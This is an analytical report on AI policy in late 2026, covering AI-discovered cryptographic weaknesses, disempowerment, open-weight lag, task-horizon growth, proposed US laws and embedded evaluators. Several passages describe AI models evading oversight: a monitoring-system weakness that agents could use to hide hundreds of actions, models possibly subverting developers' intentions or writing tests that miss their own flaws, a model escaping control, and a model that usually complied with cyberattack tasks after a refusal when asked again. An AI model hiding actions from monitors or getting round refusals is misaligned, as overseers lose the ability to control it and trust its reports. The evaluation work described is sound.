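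On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government. The companies did not identify the affected methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

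In a joint statement on 2 December, three federal bodies responsible for cybersecurity, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, had also said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they urged companies to upgrade and expected criminals and foreign adversaries to use advanced AI too. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

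Some of the confusion came from another discovery, which Anthropic had published on 30 November. One of its unreleased models had found a quantum method of attacking certain lattice problems. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on these problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the problems involve finding particular points in it. The standards use lattices with a repeating structure, which makes them efficient but also creates patterns an attacker might exploit.

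The new method is faster only in theory. Its advantage appears as the size of each structured component grows, but the standards fix that size at 256 and gain strength by adding components. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside experts, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest standard versions. The group expects researchers to improve the attack, but it can't say whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less effort.

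The unpublished weaknesses are more relevant to this question because they affect cryptography already in use. They are properties of the mathematics, so no company can patch them. The companies can give other organizations time to replace the affected encryption by keeping their methods secret, but researchers elsewhere may find the same weaknesses. A thief might also steal the findings from the companies, a risk raised in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. OpenAI and Anthropic have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

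Replacing encryption is slow because organizations often don't know everywhere they use it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027. The US government has until 2035, but its most important systems must switch sooner, by 2030 for the exchange of encryption keys and by 2031 for digital signatures, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Britain's national cybersecurity agency wants large organizations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035 (Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Whatever the deadline, companies with few engineers may take longer than the AI developers.

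Some equipment will never get the new encryption. A device may check its software with a key built into the hardware, and MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that such protections can be impossible to update after purchase. The owner then has to replace the device, which is expensive but possible.

Nobody can protect data that an adversary has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. A hospital can re-encrypt its records with a stronger method, but the stolen copy keeps the old encryption.

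The cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses this problem as an inequality in *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers* (2018). Let *x* be the number of years data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an attacker can break it. Some data will be exposed too early if *x* + *y* > *z*. Suppose records must stay secret for 10 years, replacement takes 4, and an attacker needs 12. A record stolen just before the replacement is finished will then be exposed 2 years too soon. If an AI discovery cuts the attacker's time to 8 years, that record will be exposed 6 years too soon. Finishing the replacement in 2 years would reduce the maximum gap to 4 years, but it would not protect records stolen today.

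### Would a law have handled the discoveries better?

OpenAI and Anthropic reported these weaknesses and kept their methods secret, though they seem to have had no legal duty to do either. This counts in favour of voluntary restraint. In June 2026 Anthropic had already told the designers of HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, about an attack that one of its models had helped to find. It published the attack in July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK from NIST's evaluation, according to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), so no organization had to replace it later.

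The November disclosure went less smoothly. Anthropic gave the lattice results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and rumours spread that AI had broken widely used encryption. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger': Anthropic releases lattice cryptography research* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, complained afterward that Anthropic had left outsiders to reassure the public. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, is less worried about the discovery itself, because cryptographers expect their methods to become obsolete and plan to replace them.

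A legal duty to report such discoveries to a government agency before publishing them would cover a less careful developer too, but it would create new problems. The NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it could use a weakness that is kept secret. Outside cryptographers also need to know which attacks failed before they can trust a method, and the review group asks AI developers to share this information.

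No American law could stop foreign researchers from making the same discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cite Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for a similar argument, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. The argument is strong for mathematics that several groups are close to discovering, but weaker for publishing a complete attack while people still rely on the old encryption, because a few years' delay would let many of them replace it.

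Governments could also reduce the harm by making encryption easier to replace. Eurasia Review's *When AI Accelerates Mathematics, Can Global Digital Trust Keep Up?* recommends simulating an algorithm's withdrawal and measuring how long services take to recover. A bank that needs three years to recover has a more urgent problem than one that needs three weeks, even if both use the same algorithm today.

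### Dependence and political power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control over society without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaces people in enough of these roles, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want.

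A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages needs citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to work. If automation shifts most income to AI companies, the government can fund itself even if many citizens are unemployed and unhappy. The companies can use their wealth to influence elections and the news, which makes it harder for citizens to vote for a different tax system. Each business that replaces a worker may be acting sensibly, because a competitor that uses cheaper AI could otherwise take its customers.

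A loss of political power would be difficult to reverse because people would need political power to recover it. But this argument depends on formal rights becoming ineffective. Retired people don't work but still vote and influence governments, and shareholders control companies without doing the companies' work. If people kept effective legal control of AI systems and a share of the income, they might lose their jobs without losing their influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rights would survive indefinitely once states no longer needed the people who hold them. No country has tested this, so their account is better read as a warning about a possible mechanism than as a forecast.

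Dependence on AI could become a problem much sooner. If hospitals stopped training radiologists because AI read the scans, they could not quickly return to human doctors after discovering a fault in the AI. In the United States, a new radiologist needs about nine years of medical school and specialist training. A hospital could avoid much of this delay by keeping some radiologists in practice, but it would have to pay for skills it rarely used.

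Financial interests can also strengthen opposition to later rules. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, according to CBS News, so some savers may now lose money if a law reduces its profits.

Governments have broken up powerful companies. The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906 and won in the Supreme Court in 1911. It sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect in 1984. These cases show that economic power is not always permanent, but officials needed independent courts and the support of elected politicians to act against it.

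### AI research beyond human review

Developers already use AI to write software and run experiments. If AI systems designed their successors with little human involvement, people could lose the ability to check whether the new models were safe. A flaw in one model might pass into the next through training data or code. The flawed model might also help write the tests that should have detected the flaw.

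A developer could still go back to the last model its staff understood if it had saved that model and the records of how it was trained. It would then have to repeat the later research with human review. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes a day to the company's software and one engineer can properly check 50 a day. The company would need 200 engineers to keep up. If it started checking after a year, it would also have a backlog of 3.65 million changes.

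Some reviewers already rely on AI. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did, and the cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results used AI models to help estimate how much computation the lattice attack would need. In both cases, people still set the questions and judged the answers. If nobody on a developer's staff can tell a good answer from a bad one, the developer has lost a skill that is harder to replace than the work AI did in these cases.

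Returning to an earlier model is technically possible, so this consequence is less permanent than an open release, but competition makes it harder. A company that went back a year while its rivals continued could lose its customers, and its managers would have to accept that risk because of a suspicion. A power to limit automated research, like the one the SAFE AI Act would create, could restrict every large American developer equally. It would be easier to use before companies had dismissed the people who knew how to do the research.

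### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have built factories around it, customers depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of an early British commission on motor cars, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Few people could then foresee what cars would do to cities and the air.

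Late control is difficult but possible. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and the federal government completed its ban for road vehicles in 1996. The ban prevented further exposure but could not restore the health of people the lead had already harmed. The chemicals that Congress left in use in 1976 caused a similar problem.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and keeping alternatives available, rather than banning every technology whose effects governments can't predict. For AI, that could mean offering a model only through the developer's servers before publishing its weights, or keeping enough trained staff to run a hospital without AI. Systems that can switch quickly to new encryption follow the same principle. These measures are useful even if officials guess wrong about which danger will appear first.

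### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examine decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. A planner who compares only average costs and benefits will approve too many irreversible projects, because that comparison ignores the value of being able to decide later with better information. Economists call this option value.

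Suppose a technology could be used for two periods. It has an 80% chance of being safe and yielding 10 per period, and a 20% chance of being harmful and losing 40 per period. The average result for one period is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. After the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is safe, either from research or from using it.

| How people learn the truth | Can they stop deployment? | Value of deploying now | Value of waiting one period |
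|---|---|---|---|
| Research, without deployment | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Research, without deployment | No | 0 | 8 |
| Only by using the technology | Yes | 8 | 0 |
| Only by using the technology | No | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, deploying now brings an average of 0 in the first period. In the second period, people continue only if the technology is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting for the research brings 0 in the first period and the same 8 in the second. If nobody can stop deployment, the second period also averages 0, so deploying now is worth 8 less than waiting.

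The advice is the opposite in the third row, where people can learn only by using the technology. They learn nothing by waiting and face the same gamble a period later, so deploying something they can stop is worth 8 more than waiting.

The case for delay is therefore strongest for an open-weight release that further testing could show to be dangerous, and weaker for a hosted model whose faults appear only in use. Real models fall between these cases, since tests reveal some dangers and miss others. Being able to stop deployment also helps only if doing so stops the harm. If the technology had released a disease that still caused a harm of 40 in the second period, switching off the technology would not reduce that harm.

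A small trial can help when nobody can fully reverse deployment. Suppose people first use the technology at a tenth of its full scale and learn as much as they would from full use. If the technology is safe, they expand it and gain 10 in the second period. If it is harmful, they are stuck with a tenth of the full loss, or 4. The first period again averages 0, and the second is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2. That is far better than either full deployment or waiting in the last row of the table.

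In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns over time how dangerous a new technology is, while companies decide when to adopt it in different parts of the economy. In their model, it is usually best to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster later. If possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can justify slower adoption. Companies adopt the technology too early when they don't pay for all the damage it causes, and one rule for every sector generally doesn't fully correct this.

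Regulation can also be hard to reverse. *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) points out that a society can't recover all the money it invests in controlling pollution if the danger turns out to be small. That is a reason to regulate less until more is known, while lasting pollution is a reason to regulate more. Which reason is stronger depends on the costs and on how quickly people learn.

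For AI, the spending that cannot be recovered includes money for test laboratories, specialist staff and companies' compliance systems. If making deployment stoppable cost 3 in the example in the last row of the table, deployment would be worth 5 instead of 0, although in four cases out of five the technology would be safe and spending the 3 would bring no benefit. The small trial would be worth more, 7.2, if it taught people as much as full use.

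Legislators can make a law easier to undo by having it expire unless they renew it. This protects against rules that outlive their purpose. But it also gives companies a reason to wait for the deadline and lobby against renewal, and the law could expire just as the danger it addresses becomes serious.

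## What evidence would support or undercut the claim of irreversible harm?

Some harms from AI would be very hard to undo, but that doesn't show that a country without binding oversight will suffer them, or that a law would prevent them. Anyone who predicts irreversible harm from missing oversight is making four claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true: that a serious harm will happen or become entrenched, that it will persist, that the lack of binding oversight will have contributed to it, and that feasible rules would have prevented it.

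| Part of the claim | A finding that would support it | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A serious harm happens or becomes entrenched | Investigators trace mass deaths, or damage above $1 billion, to an AI model | Incidents stay small for many years while models become far more capable, and outsiders can confirm the count |
| The harm persists | Criminals still use a downloaded model years after its developer withdrew it | Victims recover within months at a cost they can bear |
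| The lack of binding oversight contributed | Company records show that managers knew of the danger and went ahead because no rule stopped them | The same failure is just as common at companies under an enforced law |
| Feasible rules would have prevented it | A test in a proposed law reveals the fault when someone runs it afterward | The model came from a country beyond the law's reach, or no existing test could find the fault |

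The whole claim is less likely than any of its parts. If each of the four parts has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. People who find every step plausible can therefore easily overestimate the conclusion, though a 24% chance of a permanent disaster would still justify a good deal of caution.

The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 meet all four conditions. Nobody could reverse the deaths, no law required Massengill to test the medicine, and a year later Congress passed a workable rule that would have required the test. The attack on Hugging Face does not meet the first two, since the known damage was limited and the company stopped the attack itself.

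None of the incidents that leading AI developers have disclosed caused more than $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This is evidence only about sudden harm that somebody noticed and reported, and entrenchment would not appear in such a record because it has no single date or death toll. A clear sign of entrenchment would be a government that decided a model was unsafe but left it running because too many hospitals or agencies depended on it. The Fable 5 suspension is weak evidence against entrenchment. Customers lost the model for nearly three weeks without any known lasting damage, but it had been on sale for only three days, so few of them could have come to depend on it.

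### Four quiet years

No known AI failure has caused a catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. How reassuring this is depends on how often one would expect a catastrophe.

If disasters happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*), which falls below 5% once *rn* passes about 3. At the usual 95% confidence level, *n* years without a disaster are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The same calculation showed how little 400 reactor-years could prove about nuclear power before Three Mile Island.

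| Quiet years | Highest compatible rate | Chance of a disaster in the next year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year | 95% |
| 4 | 3 every 4 years | 53% |
| 10 | 3 every 10 years | 26% |
| 30 | 1 every 10 years | 10% |
| 300 | 1 every 100 years | 1% |

The second column gives upper limits, not estimates, and four years without a catastrophe fit a rate of zero even better. Those four years are strong evidence against an average rate of one catastrophe a year, which would have given only a 2% chance of seeing none. They are almost no evidence against a rate of one every 50 years.

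The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same. If it doubles each year as models improve, the early years are weaker evidence about the present. The four years then count as 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 1.875 years at the latest rate, and the highest compatible rate rises from 0.75 to 1.6 disasters a year.

Smaller incidents should be more informative because they are more common. California's attorney general has counted 80 known incidents, and none became a catastrophe. If all 80 were comparable, the rule of three would still put the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one does at almost 4%. Investigators can learn more from how close each incident came to something worse, such as whether an agent had reached systems that control medical equipment and what stopped it, but they need access to the developer's records to find out.

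### Why the new laws make a poor experiment

Frontier AI laws start at different times. California's took effect in January 2026, the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August, and New York's law follows in January 2027. Economists often use such differences in timing to measure a law's effect. If injuries fall by 10% in a state with a new factory law and by 4% in its neighbour without one, they credit the law with 6 percentage points of the fall, provided injuries in the two states would otherwise have followed similar trends.

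This works for factories because each one operates in a single state. But a handful of frontier developers sell the same models nearly everywhere. If California's law makes OpenAI add a safeguard, the safeguard also protects people in Ohio and Japan. Incidents would fall by the same amount in all three places, so comparing them would show no effect even if the law had worked well.

State reporting rules make a little more comparison possible. From 2027, researchers could check whether developers report the same incident sooner to New York, which allows 72 hours, than to California, which allows 15 days. This would show whether companies meet their deadlines, but not whether the rules make people safer.

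Without a control group, researchers can compare the same companies before and after a law. A simple count of incidents would make SB 53 look harmful, since developers disclosed many more serious ones in 2026 than in earlier years. But the models had also become more capable, companies were running far more agents, and OpenAI had started searching its old records. Researchers could adjust for some of this by counting incidents per million hours of agent work, but only if developers published the hours.

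A change in what companies do is easier to date. If several developers began monitoring their test environments in the month a law first required it, the law would be the likely reason. But companies often prepare early. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, so a comparison that starts in January 2026 would miss any changes companies made in the preceding months.

Researchers might instead compare companies just above and just below a legal threshold. SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million of annual revenue, and a developer that earns $510 million should otherwise resemble one that earns $490 million. If thousands of companies were near the threshold, the comparison could be almost as convincing as a randomized trial.

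There might be only three frontier developers on each side of the $500 million revenue line. The clearest possible result would be a serious incident at all three exempt companies and none at the three covered ones. Even if the law made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that three incidents happened at exactly those companies. Any less perfect pattern would be weak evidence. The result would also be little evidence of how the law affects OpenAI or Google, which earn far more than $500 million. A company near the line might also hold its revenue down to avoid the duties.

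Baker Botts explains that Anthropic's proposed federal law would cover a developer of very large models once its annual AI revenue passes $500 million or its annual AI research budget passes $1 billion. The spending test makes sense for safety because a company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers. It would also leave researchers with fewer exempt companies to compare with covered ones.

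Legislators could build a better experiment into the law. There are too few frontier developers to choose among them at random, as Cal/OSHA did with workplaces, but an inspector could randomly select which of the developers' test environments to examine. If the companies ran 500 tests a year in total and the inspector examined 100, researchers could compare failures in those 100 with failures in the other 400. Staff might tighten security everywhere once they expected a visit, which would make the inspections look less useful than they were.

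### Counting incidents and asking experts

Incident databases count only reported incidents, so a new reporting law can at first make their trends more misleading. Suppose the true number of incidents falls from 100 to 80 after a law takes effect, while the share that companies report rises from 20% to 50%. The database would show an increase from 20 incidents to 40, and a critic could wrongly conclude that the law had doubled the danger.

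A second, independent list helps, which is why the study of California's inspections relied on workers' compensation claims. Biologists use two samples to estimate how many fish live in a lake, and the same method could estimate the number of AI incidents. If developers report 40 incidents, victims report 30, and 12 are on both lists, the developers' list includes 40% of the incidents victims reported. If it also includes 40% of all incidents, the total is about 100, while the two lists together contain only 58.

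The estimate would probably be too low, because a dramatic incident is more likely to appear on both lists and a subtle one on neither. The method would also fail because victims often don't know that an AI agent entered their systems until its developer tells them, so their list would depend on the developers' list.

Expert forecasts can cover disasters that haven't happened. To estimate how much a law would reduce risk, a researcher could ask the same experts for the chance of a catastrophe with the law and without it. If they answered 2% and 3%, they would be judging that the law lowers the risk by one percentage point. But the law will either pass or not, so nobody can check the forecast for the other case.

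Even a forecast that can be checked takes too long to test. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 5%. Each quiet year favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so it would take 73 quiet years to favour it by 20 to 1. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for forecasters with excellent records on other questions was 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, so those forecasters' records are good evidence only of their general judgement.

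### How far do open-weight models lag behind?

One measure relevant to irreversible harm that we can already track is the time between the release of a hosted model and the release of an open-weight model with the same capabilities. During that time, the host can still withdraw those capabilities, and defenders can prepare for the open-weight release, after which nobody can withdraw them.

Epoch AI, a research institute, measures this lag with an index that combines many tests of general capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months. The gap averaged 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

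Epoch's method favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if there is at least a 5% chance that it is better. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months. The true gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder at the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that this estimate may be too high because people who run private tests often use outside hosting services, which may degrade the open-weight models.

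Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared models' cyber abilities on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, does about as well on the short tasks as the best hosted models from four months earlier. On one network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a hosted model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives a later measurement for GLM-5.3.

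| Source | Ability | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| UK AISI | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

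These readings don't show a clear trend. UK AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch's general gap grew slightly. The two use different tests, so GLM-5.3's longer lag doesn't prove that the cyber gap has widened again. UK AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two hosted models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest American hosted models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

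A model several months behind the leading ones can still do damage. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied if asked again. A full attempt on a simulated network cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and roughly $85 with the hosted models, although V4-Pro got less far.

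These tests support the view that a harmful ability can become impossible to withdraw. They don't show that criminals have caused serious damage with it, and UK AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. Faster updates would shorten the time during which the Firefox attacks work, and they wouldn't require a law on AI.

The lag matters for the fourth part of the claim too. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot are all Chinese, so an American licensing law would not stop them from publishing their weights. But if much of their progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, delaying an American release would also delay comparable open-weight models. If they would match the American model about as quickly without distillation, the case for delay would have to rest on the dangers of the hosted model itself and on giving defenders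 early access.

### Eighteen months of growth

Another measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that the task length at which Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

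Estimates of the growth rate differ widely. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete was doubling about every eight months. By mid-2026, UK AISI and Anthropic had both published estimates of about four months, based on METR's measurements.

Hashim and his co-authors write that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would apply 18 months after enactment. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/*d*) in that time.

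| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | A 16-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 | 23 times | About 9 working weeks |
| 8 months | 2.25 | 5 times | About 2 working weeks |
| Growth stops | 0 | None | 16 hours |

The factor of 23 is an extrapolation that assumes a rate from a short recent period will continue for another year and a half. The rate could fall if developers run short of chips, electricity or money, or rise if AI speeds up its own development. Nobody could confirm the top row with METR's current tasks, which don't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours. A model that can complete tasks 23 times as long would still fail half of them, and it wouldn't necessarily be 23 times as dangerous.

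Even the slower rate would be a problem for a law that named specific tests, because the tests would be 18 months old when they took effect and models might by then complete tasks five times as long. If a hosted model acquired a dangerous ability on the day the act became law, an open-weight lag of four to seven months would put the same ability in a downloadable model 11 to 14 months before most of the act applied.

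A new regulator would use the 18 months to hire staff and develop its tests, and the act's emergency powers would apply almost immediately. Congress could take much longer than 18 months to pass a bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats published the draft federal framework in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), but it had not become law by December. Obernolte, one of the six, called it "a frustratingly slow process" in September, Saxena reported. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it would have nearly tripled between June and December.

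The new Congress may move faster, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau and colleagues add that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their committees' authority.

### The evidence dilemma

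Governments have to decide before most of this evidence arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". It warns that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm (passage reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw, 2026).

A government doesn't need proof of all four parts before it acts. Let *p* be the chance that a serious danger is real, *H* the harm it would cause, *e* the share of that harm a rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *C*. If the harm would be $1 trillion and a $5 billion rule would prevent half of it, the rule is worth having if *p* is more than 1%. If the rule would prevent only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because it doesn't cover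 foreign models, *p* has to be more than 5%.

People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the law, because they expect it to prevent different amounts of harm. Someone who thinks society can adapt and recover will also use a smaller *H*. The formula doesn't cover whether to wait. Waiting is valuable if better evidence will arrive in time to use it, but much less valuable if the only new evidence would be the disaster itself.

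Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think evidence from laws like SB 53 can help ease this dilemma. They also note that dangers that seemed hypothetical when California passed the law, such as models entering outside databases without permission, have since been documented. Those events made *p* easier to estimate for cyber incidents, but much less so for biological weapons or a gradual loss of political power, where nobody has comparable cases to count.

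The proposals before Congress also differ in who would bear the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control foreseeably threatened, in the near future, to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If the evidence were inconclusive, a dangerous model could stay on sale under Anthropic's draft, while the MONITOR Act's licensing rule could keep a harmless one off the market.

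## Can audits, standards and whistleblowers do the work of binding rules?

None of the bills before Congress has become law, so much of the evidence about a model's dangers has to come from auditors the developer invites, government testers it agrees to work with, and employees who decide to speak out. Some of these people have a lot of access, but it is less clear whether they can make a developer act on what they find.

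### An audit experiment in Gujarat

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency can expect more work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of having someone else choose and pay the auditor.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution, and report to the factory and the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than it usually cost to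 take and analyse the samples.

The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 into a new system and left 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central fund. Factories in the old system paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

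In the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory below the legal limit, many of them only just below it. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest firms. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

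Even rechecking a random 20% of an auditor's readings is likely to catch one who cheats often. A single false reading has an 80% chance of going unchecked, but the chance that ten all go unchecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They think the changes depend on each other. For example, a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating the readings would achieve less if auditors still needed the factory to rehire them.

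Having a second auditor repeat the work would be a harder way to check an audit of AI than one of pollution. Pollution has legal limits, and two laboratories that test the same water should get similar results, but there are few agreed ways to measure whether a model is safe. A second auditor could still repeat simpler checks, such as whether a test environment can reach the internet, which Anthropic got wrong in 2026.

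Gujarat's pollution control board could also fine factories, close them or cut off their electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that honest audits make a regulator more effective, but it doesn't show that audits can replace one.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI already used outside testers, and *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described their work as a protection against blind spots. In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman pledged to embed evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, with access similar to an employee's. Both companies had signed up evaluators by December, but on different terms.

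The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might be honest, but a harsh report could cost it much more in lost business than the evaluation fee.

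In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company gave up any right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

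Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of inspectors and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The law also stops a bank from sending its inspectors away and lets their agency order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish what it finds.

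OpenAI started with a small trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not reveal what it had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

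On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo plans to have six people work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training has rewarded models for subverting their developer's intentions, whether models have tried to do so during tests or internal use, and whether the company would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

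In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the terms of its agreements with them fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls only for an independent external auditor. If both claims are right, OpenAI has met this weaker commitment but not Altman's promise.

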